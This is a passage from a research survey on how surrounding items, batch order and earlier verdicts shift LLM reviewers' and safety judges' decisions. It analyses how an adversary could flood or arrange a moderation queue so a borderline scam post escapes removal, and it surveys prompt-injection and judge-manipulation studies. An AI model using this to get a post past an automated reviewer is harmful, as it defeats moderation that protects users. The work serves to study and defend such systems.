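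Contrast effects and the gambler's fallacy are more likely to carry over to AI reviewers, because neither requires a body. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports threshold priming in several older models and notes that models may learn biases from the text and human feedback used to train them. But a model trained on descriptions of the gambler's fallacy could still avoid it when giving verdicts, or commit it much more strongly than people do.

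The human studies suggest testing whether the most recent verdict matters more than older ones, and whether the effect is strongest after items that resemble the target. Asylum judges reacted about three times as strongly when the previous applicant had the same nationality. It is less clear how a flood of harmless items would affect an AI reviewer. Most AI reviewers get no feedback between items, so they would become stricter if they behaved like the people in the dots experiment. A reviewer that stores maintainers' reactions to its comments is more like the people who received feedback, and might become more lenient.

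If the effect in models is no larger than in asylum judges, small experiments will miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.3 percentage points at an approval rate of about 40%, a researcher would need roughly 3,500 independent verdicts in each condition. Testing the same items in both conditions would reduce that number. This is much easier with a model than with a judge because the model retains nothing from the first test.

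## Experiments that choose what surrounds the target

An experimenter can find out which way earlier items push a verdict by keeping the target fixed, varying what surrounds it and comparing the verdicts. Researchers have done this with language models in three main ways since 2024, and have found effects in different directions.

### The same documents after good and bad ones

The first of these experiments, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, adapted the human study of threshold priming. They used ten search topics for which people had already graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a complete answer). In each trial, they drew four or eight grade 2 passages as targets, put four or eight irrelevant passages or complete answers before them, and asked the model to score the whole batch in one prompt. They ran 20 trials per topic on four models, all now long out of date.

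The table shows how much higher the same targets scored after irrelevant passages than after complete answers, averaged over the ten topics.

| Model | 4 passages, then 4 targets | 4 passages, then 8 targets | 8 passages, then 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.49 | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4 | +0.59 | +0.50 | +0.77 |
| LLaMa2-13B | +0.39 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| LLaMa2-70B | +0.39 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

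Most of the differences are contrast effects, and some are large. GPT-4 gave the targets an average grade of 1.29 after eight complete answers and 2.06, close to the human grade, after eight irrelevant passages. Increasing the number of earlier passages from four to eight strengthened the effect in both GPT models but not in the LLaMa models.

LLaMa2-70B's average effect went from clear contrast to a slight, barely significant reversal (p = 0.049), but the effect varied widely by topic. With eight passages before eight targets, the model scored targets about legionella 0.42 higher after complete answers and targets about daily life in Thailand 0.43 lower. Five topics showed a significant reversal and two showed significant contrast. An adversary who knew only the average would expect no effect, and one who tried to manipulate scores on a particular topic could shift them strongly in the wrong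 direction.

The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. The topic on the biology of exons had only 15 grade-2 passages, so in a condition with eight targets, each model's 160 target scores came from at most 15 different texts. The consistency across topics is more convincing. GPT-4 showed significant contrast in at least nine of the ten topics at the longest setting.

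Two features of the design limit what an adversary could learn from it. Chen and colleagues never had the models score a target alone, so the gap could arise because bad passages raise later scores, because good passages lower them, or both. The models also scored the earlier passages before reaching the targets, so the gap could have come through the text channel or the verdict channel.

In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on 49 topics with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, and added targets of grade 1. They wanted to test whether telling a model to imitate a personality reduces the effect. They count the settings in which each personality shrank the gap, but don't report how large the gap was without a personality instruction. They also measure the gap as an absolute difference, which ignores direction and would be above zero from random variation alone.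 The follow-up therefore adds little evidence about the size or direction of threshold priming.

### Histories of approvals and rejections

Temkit used running conversations instead of batches. For each item, the model answered yes or no to whether some code was production-ready, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. "Yes" amounts to approval in all three cases. Each test item came either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their answers. The earlier answers were about 90% "no" in one version, about 90% "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third.

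Each of the three questions had 21 test items, split equally among clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous. The experiment covered twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each combination ran ten times, although usage limits cut short the runs for two Gemini models, for a total of about 84,000 calls.

Temkit scripted correct earlier answers, with "yes" for good items and "no" for bad ones. A mostly negative history therefore also contained mostly bad items. As in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the design can't separate the influence of the texts from that of the verdicts.

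In 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer with the history differed from its most common answer without one. The rate was 29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals. Random variation probably accounts for only a few percentage points of the overall rate, because in about 88% of cases the model had given the same answer every time it saw the item alone.

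Temkit suggests that code was affected most because "production-ready" is a vaguer standard than "appropriate" or "healthy". Five outside annotators also agreed less about code when sorting items into good, bad and ambiguous. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.28 for code and at least 0.62 for comments and meals. An AI reviewer's verdict on the reversed security fix might be more stable if the question were narrower, such as whether the change removes a permission check.

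The evidence for comments is weaker. Their average score was significantly different from zero in a simple test, but a confidence interval that accounts for there being only 21 comments just reaches zero. The result could depend on the particular comments Temkit wrote.

Items that a model judged inconsistently without a history shifted more, as the threshold model predicts. On Temkit's scale, the average shift was 0.135 for the most uncertain items and 0.041 for those with a unanimous answer. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of the shift, but random variation accounts for part of it. If a model says "yes" half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by about 18 percentage points on average by chance. The average shifts are less affected because random changes in opposite directions cancel.

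Larger models usually moved less than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-4.1 Nano's average score was about three times as far from zero as GPT-5.2's, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was nearly twice as far as Opus 4.6's. All of these models have been superseded. The trend suggests that current models might be more stable, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 still showed a significant effect.

### The conflict over direction

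It is unclear whether the histories made the reviewers stricter or more lenient, because the text of Temkit's paper contradicts its scoring formula. After a mostly negative or balanced history, the score is the share of "no" answers with the history minus the share without it. After a mostly positive history, the score is calculated the same way from "yes" answers. A negative score after a mostly negative history should therefore mean fewer "no" answers, but the text describes it as a move towards "no".

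| History | Average score | Meaning under the formula | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" rises by 11.3 points | A move towards "no" |
| Balanced | −0.101 | "Yes" rises by 10.1 points | A move towards "no" |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" rises by 5.3 points | A weaker move towards "yes" |

Temkit takes the overall average of −0.054 as a drift towards "no" after any kind of history, but the average mixes changes in "no" answers with changes in "yes" answers. Two of the three histories count "no" answers, so a uniform move towards "yes" would also produce a negative average. Converting all three into changes in "yes" answers gives an average rise of 8.9 points.

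The token probabilities, which don't use the disputed score, support the formula. Without a history, the probability that an answer about a code item would begin with "yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. This probability rose significantly in both models after either kind of one-sided history, whether the history had 5 turns or 50.

On these code items, a balanced history of 50 turns produced scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama. Assuming that nearly every answer began with "yes" or "no", these scores can't mean a move towards "no". The share of "no" answers was already about 87% for GPT-4.1 Nano and 86% for Llama, so rises of 30 and 45 percentage points would have taken it well over 100%.

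These two models' verdicts on code review almost certainly moved towards "yes". The direction for the other ten models is unsettled because it depends on whether the analysis followed the formula as printed. Temkit calls the effect "Assimilation, not contrast" in the description of the study's public repository, which covers an earlier version with eleven models. The repository also lists a file of individual responses that records the type of history and the model's answer for each one. Counting the "yes" answers in that file would settle the direction.

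If the formula is right, one reason any history might make a reviewer more lenient is that the reviewer learns the standard from the earlier answers. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano was very strict. It gave "yes" an average probability of 0.13, even though Temkit considered a third of the code items clearly good. Every history included some good code with the answer "yes", which could have shown the model that its standard was too high.

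Another of Temkit's analyses fits this explanation. Under the formula, verdicts moved towards the expected answer by 5.5 points when that answer matched the majority of the history, and by 11.6 points when it was the opposite. However, a general move towards "yes" could also explain this result, because Temkit recorded "yes" as the expected answer for all ambiguous items.

If the models were learning a standard from correct answers, an adversary would struggle to reproduce the effect, because the earlier verdicts in a live queue are the reviewer's own. An overly strict reviewer would reject much of the good code an adversary submitted, so its history would contain examples of excessive strictness.

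There may also have been a contrast effect. Temkit fitted a regression in which an ambiguous item's chance of a "yes" rose by about 21 points after a mostly negative history, 16 after a balanced one and 4 after a mostly positive one. Comparing items with earlier ones, or expecting a certain share of each answer, would produce that order, while imitating earlier answers would produce the reverse. The same regression implies almost no change for clearly bad items after balanced or mostly positive histories, so an obvious threat or obviously dangerous code would gain almost nothing from them.

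If the text is right instead, negative histories made the reviewers stricter, and the models were largely imitating earlier answers. To test whether the word "no" or the act of rejecting was responsible, Temkit asked two models "Should this code be rejected?", so that "no" meant approval. With only 21 items, the differences were too small to interpret.

### How much history it takes

In Temkit's main experiment, 5 earlier turns had about the same effect as 50, so an adversary may not need to submit many items. The correlation between history length and score was −0.001. Balanced histories had a slightly larger effect as they grew, but the trend was weak.

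The effect might need fewer than five turns. Temkit tested nothing shorter, and a single earlier verdict seemed to be enough for the asylum judges. The effect can also keep growing after five turns. When the history given to Llama 3.2 3B grew from 5 turns to 50, the model's probability of "yes" rose by a further 0.04 after mostly negative histories and 0.13 after mostly positive ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, eight passages had more effect than four on the GPT models, which is another reason not to treat five as a general limit.

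Temkit also tested whether the position of the unusual items matters. Two models reviewed code after 50 turns, of which 45 were balanced and five were biased towards "no". The average score was −0.36 when the five came at the start, −0.39 when they came at the end and −0.38 when they were spread throughout. Temkit concludes that five biased turns are enough wherever they appear.

The comparison with a balanced history undermines this. With 50 balanced turns and no extra bias, the same two models scored −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38. The 45 balanced turns can account for the whole shift, so moving the other five, which have no measurable effect, can't show whether position matters. To test position, an experimenter would need background turns that don't shift verdicts themselves.

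Trivia comes closer to such a background. Temkit replaced the 50 balanced turns with questions such as the capital of France, and their answers. GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05, which was not significantly different from zero, and Llama's shrank from −0.45 to −0.18. Most of the shift therefore depended on the earlier turns being reviews, not just on the conversation being long. At least with these two models, an adversary would shift scores much less by filling the context with irrelevant text than by filling it with items for review.

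### Harmful sentences in a long list

The experiments so far vary the quality of the earlier items. A flood of harmless posts could also make harmful ones harder to detect by diluting them. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested this by giving a model numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, and asking it for the numbers of the harmful ones.

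Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) on lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences. Harmful sentences made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of each list. The researchers built 128 random lists for each setting, using separate datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

They also had each model judge the sentences one at a time. The models then caught most of the harmful sentences but also flagged many harmless ones. In the hate speech dataset, for example, 38% of the sentences were hateful. Llama 3 caught 89% of those, but it flagged 71% of all the sentences in the dataset.

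In the lists, the share of sentences that the models flagged was close to the share that was harmful. The models seemed better at estimating how many sentences were harmful than at finding them. Recall, the proportion of harmful sentences that a model catches, was generally lower than in single-sentence review. It was lowest when harmful sentences were rare, and it fell as the lists grew longer.

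In another test, which was closer to flooding a queue, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall fell in all three models, consistent with what Matter and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

Part of the fall could come from a moving cut-off. Suppose harmful sentences score two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, scores in both groups are normally distributed, and the reviewer flags exactly as many sentences as are truly harmful. If half the list is harmful, the reviewer catches 84% of the harmful sentences. If 5% is harmful, it has to raise its cut-off to avoid flagging too many, and it catches only 52%. It can still tell harmful sentences from harmless ones equally well, but borderline sentences now fall below the cut-off.

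If that is what happens, a flood of harmless posts would help the gold post by raising the cut-off for everything in the batch. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Recall also fell in longer lists with the same share of harmful sentences, so length itself seems to make the task harder.

The models don't always track the true share so well. When Hida and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B screen papers, batching made it include more papers in the reviews where few belonged. If an AI reviewer followed that pattern, adding harmless posts would make it flag a larger share than if it judged each post alone. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models did the opposite. The tasks differ in many ways, including whether the model gives a verdict on every item or only lists the ones it picks, and neither study shows which difference matters.

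Position also had an effect. In lists of about 50 sentences, a quarter of them harmful, Ghorbanpour and Fraser put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. The models usually detected them most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last, although Mistral did slightly better with the middle third on two of the datasets. An adversary who could choose the order would therefore put the target near the end. But harmful sentences in the last third also came after more than 30 harmless ones, so the lower detection rate there could be due to the late position, the long harmless run, or both.

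Some of the recall lost in going from single sentences to lists may be due to the format. The models answered "yes" or "no" for a single sentence but wrote out numbers for a list, and the two prompts presented their examples differently. The tests that change the mix within a list avoid this problem because the instructions stay the same. Small models from 2023 and 2024 may also have had more trouble with lists of 200 sentences than current models would.

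### Safety judges that keep their verdicts

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (June 2026) seems at first to show that such effects should be small. In the study, 13 models judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe. Each request came without a note, with a note explaining an unfamiliar term or event, or with a note that belonged to a different request.

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges kept their verdicts more than 70% of the time when they received a note. They changed their verdicts about twice as often on 194 English requests that referred to slang or events from after July 2024. On the English requests, correct notes raised the average F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Irrelevant notes hardly affected accuracy.

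These results are compatible with Temkit's. Models that kept more than 70% of their verdicts could still have changed almost 30%, and Temkit's models kept 84.7% of theirs. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual verdicts change, if about as many become wrong as become right. The notes explained terms and didn't include other submissions or earlier verdicts. In Temkit's experiments, other submissions and earlier verdicts had much more effect than trivia did.

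Some judges changed their verdicts more readily than others, and the ranking was similar across datasets and whether or not the notes were relevant. Nemotron Safety Guard, a model trained specifically to judge safety, changed its verdicts the most in all four experiments. Specialised training therefore doesn't guarantee stable verdicts, and an operator can't assume that a result for one judge applies to another.

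The researchers also redefined what counted as unsafe to test whether the judges would follow a changed safety policy. The judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, but they should have changed more than 15%. They adapted more than twice as well when the prompt didn't mention safety and asked them to sort requests into "1" and "2".

This matters for the gold post, which violates only the operator's own policy. A judge that applies its own safety standard instead might approve the post even without influence from the surrounding posts. The judge's rigidity would then help the scammer. A death threat is different because it violates both the policy and the judge's own standard.

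### What the experiments predict for a flood

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Chen and colleagues compared good neighbours with bad ones. Temkit compared a history with no history, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser compared lists with different shares of harmful sentences. An adversary needs to know how a flood of submissions compares with ordinary traffic.

Most ordinary posts are harmless, so a flood of harmless ones would hardly change a running conversation. A flood of blatantly bad posts would replace a mostly positive history with a mostly negative one. Under Temkit's formula, this would raise the average chance of approval from 5.3 to 11.3 points above the level without a history, a gain of 6 points for the adversary. If the text is right, the second figure has the opposite sign, and the average would fall from 5.3 points above that level to 11.3 points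 below it, a loss of nearly 17 points.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results seem to favour the defender against a flood of bad posts, since recall rose with the share of harmful sentences. But the researchers averaged recall over all the harmful sentences in a list, many of them explicit, and didn't track a borderline sentence surrounded by blatant ones. Suppose a list contains twelve death threats and the gold post, and the model flags only the threats. Recall is 92%, yet the gold post passes. To test this, an experimenter would have to keep one borderline target in the list and change only how extreme the other harmful items are.

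The form of the answer may also matter. When a model grades every item on a scale, it can give a mediocre item a higher grade because the previous ones were terrible. When it picks harmful items out of a list, it also has to decide how many to pick. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains why their biases run in opposite directions, but the bias may change when an operator switches from grades to a list of violations.

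The table shows each result as the approval or removal of a borderline post. A higher relevance score in Chen and colleagues' study counts as approval.

| Design | Comparison | Flood of harmless items | Flood of blatantly bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, graded passages in one prompt | The opposite kind of flood | Removal likelier | Approval likelier, except with LLaMa2-70B in longer batches |
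| Temkit, if the formula is right | No history | Approval likelier, by about 5 points | Approval likelier, by about 11 points |
| Temkit, if the text is right | No history | Approval likelier, by about 5 points | Removal likelier, by about 11 points |
| Ghorbanpour and Fraser, harmful sentences in a list | A different share of harmful sentences | Approval likelier | Removal likelier on average, but untested for a borderline item among blatant ones |
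| *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, explanatory notes | No note | Little change, if other posts act like irrelevant notes | Little change, if other posts act like irrelevant notes |

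## How often verdicts change when batches are reshuffled

Experiments in which researchers chose a target's neighbours give conflicting results about which way those neighbours shift the verdict. A simpler experiment is to have the same items judged again in new random batches and count the verdicts that change. This can't show the direction of the effect, but it shows how much verdicts depend on the other items in the batch when nobody is arranging them. Xie and Alanwar published the most thorough test of this kind in October 2026.

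Each of the three tasks used 2,000 items. In the harm task, models rated social media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as harmful at level 2 or above. Level 2 covers insults and harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, models marked school science answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and the decision was whether the answer was correct. In the star task, models predicted the ratings of Yelp reviews, and the decision was whether the customer gave at least four stars.

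Each model judged each of the 2,000 items alone and in batches of 25, using three random divisions into batches. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not change a verdict. Because even trivial changes to a prompt can shift some verdicts, the researchers also measured baselines for three changes that should make no difference. They renamed the item labels (m0 instead of c0, and so on), reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of many at once, which measures numerical noise.

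The table gives the share of decisions that changed, as a range across models.

| Task | Five models with 4–9 billion parameters: new batches | Largest baseline | Four models with 14–32 billion parameters: new batches | Largest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% | 8.4–14.6% | 2.6–5.5% |
| Grading | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% | 5.9–10.6% | 1.8–4.7% |
| Stars | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

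On harm and grading, new batches changed about one decision in seven for the smaller models and one in ten for the larger ones. For every model, the rate of change was at least four percentage points above the largest baseline.

Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar decided to call the effect general only if it clearly exceeded the baselines by two points on both grading and star ratings, for at least three of the five smaller models. All five met this threshold for grading, but none did for star ratings, so the researchers claim generality only for judgements with real ambiguity. The models gave a different number of stars to 16–21% of the reviews, but about four in five of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off.

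Larger models are much less sensitive to trivial changes than very small ones, but not reliably less sensitive to batching. In a separate sample of comments, renaming an item's label changed 24.2% of decisions by the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 3.2% by the 4-billion model and 1.1% by the 8-billion model. Moving the comments from single prompts into batches changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8%, respectively. On the main harm sample, batching changed 17.0% of the 32-billion model's decisions. An operator who tests a reviewer only with small prompt changes could wrongly conclude that its verdicts are stable.

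Smaller batches help only a little. With five items in a prompt, 9–16% of harm and grading decisions differed from the verdicts given when each item was judged alone, compared with 12–23% with fifty items. The batch format itself may cause some of these changes, but the results suggest that an adversary might not need to fill a batch of 25 to have some influence.

These results come from open models that answered without reasoning first. The researchers turned off reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models that had one. They also tested one closed model, Jev 1.13, which a moderation system for Chinese video comments uses with 16 comments per request. Batching the comments by topic instead of in file order changed 6.7% and 8.7% of its decisions on two datasets, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% when the same batches ran twice. The evidence for this model is weaker, though, because rewording the rubric changed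 almost as many decisions (5.8% and 7.1%). Nobody has published this kind of test for the strongest closed models of late 2026, for reviewers that reason at length, or for code review.

### Separating order, slot and membership

Putting an item in a new random batch changes the batch's membership, its order and the item's slot at once. To separate their effects, Xie and Alanwar built batches that changed only some of the three. The last column averages the results on harm and grading over the five smaller models.

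| What the researchers did | Order of neighbours | Item's slot | Neighbours | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the item in place and shuffled the others | New | Same | Same | 10.8% |
| Shuffled the whole batch | New | New | Same | 13.6% |
| Kept the item in place and replaced its neighbours | New | Same | New | 13.1% |
| Drew a new random batch | New | New | New | 14.8% |

The rates can't be added together, because the same borderline items tend to flip whichever factor changes, but subtraction still gives each factor's share. Shuffling a whole batch changes 13.6% of decisions, and drawing new neighbours as well raises that to 14.8%, so membership adds 1.2 points, or 8% of the total. Likewise, the slot adds 1.7 points, or 12%. Order alone accounts for 10.8 points, or 73%, including numerical noise. The last 7% comes from combinations, where certain neighbours matter only if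 the item is in a certain slot.

Membership looks more important when measured by how much it moves the underlying scores than by how many verdicts it flips. Under the square-root law, a source of variation added to an already large amount causes few extra flips. If membership contributes 15% of the variation from context, removing it cuts flips by only about 8%.

To measure more precisely how much of the variation came from batch membership, the researchers divided the items into batches at random twice and ran every batch in nine different orders. Membership accounted for 11–22% of the variation, depending on the model and task, and its share was clearly above zero in every case. A measure they had chosen beforehand gave 22–44%, but it overstated the effect because it gave too much weight to the first slot.

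Only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed when its neighbours were reordered, compared with 9.9–11.8% in the other slots tested. A likely reason is that the model writes this verdict first, so no other verdict can influence it.

Because order affects verdicts more than the choice of neighbours does, an adversary who can submit the neighbours but not arrange them has less control over the outcome. Even if the same 24 posts surround a gold post every time, the verdicts on some gold posts will keep changing if the scheduler shuffles the batch. If the scheduler instead fills each batch by time of arrival, an adversary who submits all 24 also controls their order and the gold post's slot.

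### Editing the verdicts and the texts separately

To compare the text channel with the verdict channel, Xie and Alanwar took 200 targets per task and placed each in the middle of a batch and, separately, at the end. They stopped the model just before it wrote the target's verdict, edited what came before, and recorded the next-token probabilities. They took the replacement texts and verdicts from a second batch with the same target but different neighbours.

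The ranges cover the five smaller models on harm and grading.

| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from the other batch, texts kept | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from the other batch, verdicts kept | 9–26% |
| Both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the neighbours received alone | 2–12% |
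| Every neighbour's text replaced by a dash | 12–41% |

Swapping the texts and swapping the verdicts have effects of similar strength. Swapping both usually changed fewer decisions than swapping either one alone. When only one is swapped, the verdicts no longer match the texts beside them, and this mismatch itself seems to make the model less certain. An adversary can't create the mismatch directly, because the reviewer writes its own verdicts, so the 9–22% for swapping both is the closest to a real queue.

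The paper reports only how many of the experiment's decisions changed, not which way, but the results of one edit partly show the direction. Replacing every earlier verdict on the harm task with "safe" changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. In batches, that model normally marks about 60% of comments as harmful and accepts the other 40%. If the edit had only made the model stricter, no more than those 40% could have changed. Assuming that the 200 targets resemble the full sample, at least 22% of them must have gone from harmful to acceptable.

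The opposite edit gives a similar result. The smaller version of Gemma 4 judges 31% of comments harmful in batches, but setting all earlier verdicts to the most harmful level changed 54% of its decisions. At most 31% could have changed from harmful to acceptable, so at least 23% of the targets must have changed from acceptable to harmful. In both cases, many verdicts moved toward the edited ones, which is called assimilation. The models would never have produced such extreme histories themselves, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what happens in real queues.

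An earlier "safe" verdict seems to matter only when it is attached to a real comment. When the researchers replaced the neighbours' texts with dashes, 15% of Qwen3-4B's decisions changed. When they also set every earlier verdict to "safe", only 13% changed, so the models were not simply continuing a run of identical digits. The model may be inferring a standard from the pairs of comments and verdicts, so that insults marked as safe suggest a lax policy.

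If so, a run of plainly harmless posts would do little for the scammer through this channel, because approving them is correct under any policy. The scammer would first need the reviewer to approve several dubious posts, which is hard to arrange when the reviewer usually removes them.

### Why accuracy hides the changes

Operators usually check a reviewer by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a model judges 100 posts in two different random batches:

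| Posts | First batch | Second batch | Verdict changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | Right | No |
| 10 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 10 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | No |

The model is 80% accurate both times, but 20 of the 100 verdicts changed. If the gold post is among the ten in the second row, the scammer benefits without any change in the model's accuracy.

In general, if e₁ and e₂ are the error rates in the two conditions and e₁₂ is the share of items that are wrong in both, the flip rate is

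F = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂.

Here that is 20% + 20% − 2 × 10% = 20%. Equal accuracy fixes e₁ and e₂ but not e₁₂. The number of changed verdicts could range from 0, if the model made the same 20 errors both times, to 40, if it made 20 different errors the second time. At the error rates Xie and Alanwar observed, 20–38%, two equally accurate sets of verdicts could differ on no items at all or on as many as 41–74% of them.

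The main quality measure was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen positive item, such as a harmful comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. For the smaller models, moving from single prompts to batches changed this measure by −0.033 to +0.010, while putting items in new batches changed 11–22% of decisions. For the larger models judging harm, batching improved the measure by 0.011 to 0.057, so a validation on labelled comments would have favoured batching even though 8.4–14.6% of those models' decisions depended on the batch.

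This measure also ignores where the cut-off lies, so it can miss a general shift towards leniency. The smaller Gemma 4 counted 49% of comments as harmful when they were submitted one at a time and 31% in batches, and Granite went from 59% to 43%. Three of the four larger models also became more lenient, by 9 to 17 percentage points. With any of these models, an operator who switched to batches without adjusting the cut-off would let many more comments through, and a scammer would benefit without doing anything. However, GLM-4 counted 48% as harmful both ways, and Qwen3-4B went from 58% to 60%.

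### Screening papers for literature reviews

In the screening experiment by Hida and colleagues (August 2026), batching changed between 5.6% and 26.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's individual decisions across the five literature reviews, with an average of 16.0%. For GPT-5 mini, a newer closed model, the range was 1.3% to 14.0% and the average was 5.7%.

Batching pushed many of Llama's decisions in the same direction within a review, unlike a random reshuffle. The shift was towards inclusion in the four reviews where few papers belonged and towards exclusion in the balanced review, where 78 papers went from included to excluded and two went the other way.

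In one review, where 71 of 2,048 papers were relevant, batching raised Llama's overall score even though most of the verdicts it changed became wrong. The F2 score, an accuracy measure that penalises missed papers more heavily than false inclusions, rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Of the 114 verdicts that changed, 29 became right, all for relevant papers Llama had previously missed. The other 85 became wrong, as Llama lost 13 relevant papers it had found and added 72 irrelevant ones. The net gain of 16 relevant papers was enough to raise the score.

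The reversal in the balanced review comes from a single set of 300 papers. The researchers used only one random arrangement and ran each condition once. They also compared batches with single prompts instead of with other batches, so their flip rates include the effects of both the neighbours and the batch format.

### Equal ranking quality, different selections

Search systems have a similar problem when a model scores several documents in one prompt and the system keeps those above a cut-off. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five ways and tested it on 18 document collections. For each query, the model scored 100 documents, 20 to a prompt, in ten random orders.

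The five versions scored within 0.010 of each other on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how well the top ten results are ranked, but they differed much more in how consistently they selected documents. The researchers measured this consistency by dividing the number of documents kept under both of two orders by the number kept under either. This overlap averaged 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable. If the same number of documents is kept under each order, about a fifth of those kept under one are dropped under the other at an overlap of 0.66, and about a tenth at 0.84.

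GPT-5.4 ranked documents better than all five trained versions but had an overlap of only 0.71. Some of its inconsistency may be noise, since the researchers didn't measure how much its scores vary when the order stays the same. None of the scorers they trained reasoned step by step before scoring, and they didn't test models built to do so.

Frohmann and colleagues also removed one of the 100 documents at random, added the next-ranked document at the end, and kept the rest in order. Among the 99 documents common to both lists, the top ten changed for 74.6% of queries with the untrained model, while average ranking quality changed by only 0.001. The model scored the documents in consecutive groups of 20, so removing a document early in the list shifts every later one by one place and moves some into a different prompt.

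The same could happen in a review queue that fills batches in order of arrival. One extra submission would shift every later item by one slot and push some into the next batch. An adversary could therefore change many verdicts with a single post, but would have no obvious way to predict which ones would change or how.

Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that a document's estimated relevance in search changes with the composition of its batch as well as with the order. In Frohmann and colleagues' analysis, a document's slot and the prompt it landed in explained less than a fifth of the variation in the untrained model's scores. The rest may come from the documents beside it, though other interactions may also contribute. A submitter who aimed only for a favourable slot would therefore leave most of the variation to chance.

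### What reshuffling can show about an adversary

The reshuffling experiments show that changing the batch can change a verdict, at least for ambiguous items and the models tested. An outsider can partly control the batch, but the experiments don't establish that anyone can use that control to steer verdicts.

A flip rate includes changes in both directions, but the adversary needs to know in advance which batches will help a particular post. Many posts may have no helpful batch that the adversary can easily find. When Xie and Alanwar compared six batches for each item on harm and grading, between half and three quarters of the items received the same decision in all six.

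The flip rate isn't an upper limit on what an adversary could do, because random batches rarely resemble a flood. If half the posts in a queue are harmful, about 94% of random batches will give a post between 8 and 16 harmful neighbours out of 24, and only one in 17 million will give it 24. Batch membership might matter little in the experiments partly because random batches are so alike. Surrounding the gold post with 24 death threats could move its score much further than any random batch did, or hardly at all.

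To test for steering, an experimenter would choose an arrangement, predict the resulting verdict, and then count successes on items not used to choose the arrangement. Xie and Alanwar came close to this in an earlier study that surrounded 144 borderline comments with either benign or harmful neighbours. They report that the neighbours affected the verdicts of the closed moderation model and four of the five smaller open models. The fifth model's probabilities shifted but didn't often cross the cut-off. They don't say which kind of neighbour made removal more likely.

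## Experiments with a deliberate adversary

A limited search of papers published since 2025 found no study in which someone arranges the order of a review queue, or floods it, to change the verdict on a separate target item. Published attacks cover only parts of that problem.

Attackers in most of these studies manipulate the item being judged. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes the usual case, in which an authorised submitter uses their own exam answer, code or post to manipulate the evaluation. Someone manipulating a queue would instead leave the target item unchanged and alter what surrounds it.

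*Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) comes closest to this because it puts a malicious item in the same prompt as other people's items. However, that item contains a command, and the other items are questions to answer, not submissions to review. Four other studies measure verdicts on code but change information about the target itself. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested misleading descriptions of code changes, as did *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026). *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave models the conclusion of an earlier check, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) gave them false notes from an analysis tool.

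| Study | What the experimenters changed | Where they changed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Yao | Commands to the model | Another item in the batch | Answers to maths and reading questions |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Assurances and descriptions | The instructions, or the target's own submission | Verdicts on code |
| Melo and colleagues | Descriptions | The target's own submission | Verdicts on code |
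| Shahriar and colleagues | Author, task wording and earlier verdicts | The prompt, with the code unchanged | Verdicts on code |
| Liu and Gao | Notes about specific lines | The prompt, with the code unchanged | Verdicts on code |

None of the five studies placed ordinary items without commands around a fixed target and measured the verdict on that target. Melo and colleagues had each code change reviewed separately, and say they did not test attacks split across several changes. Xie and Alanwar chose which items appeared next to borderline comments, but didn't report the direction of the effect.

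### Commands hidden in another item

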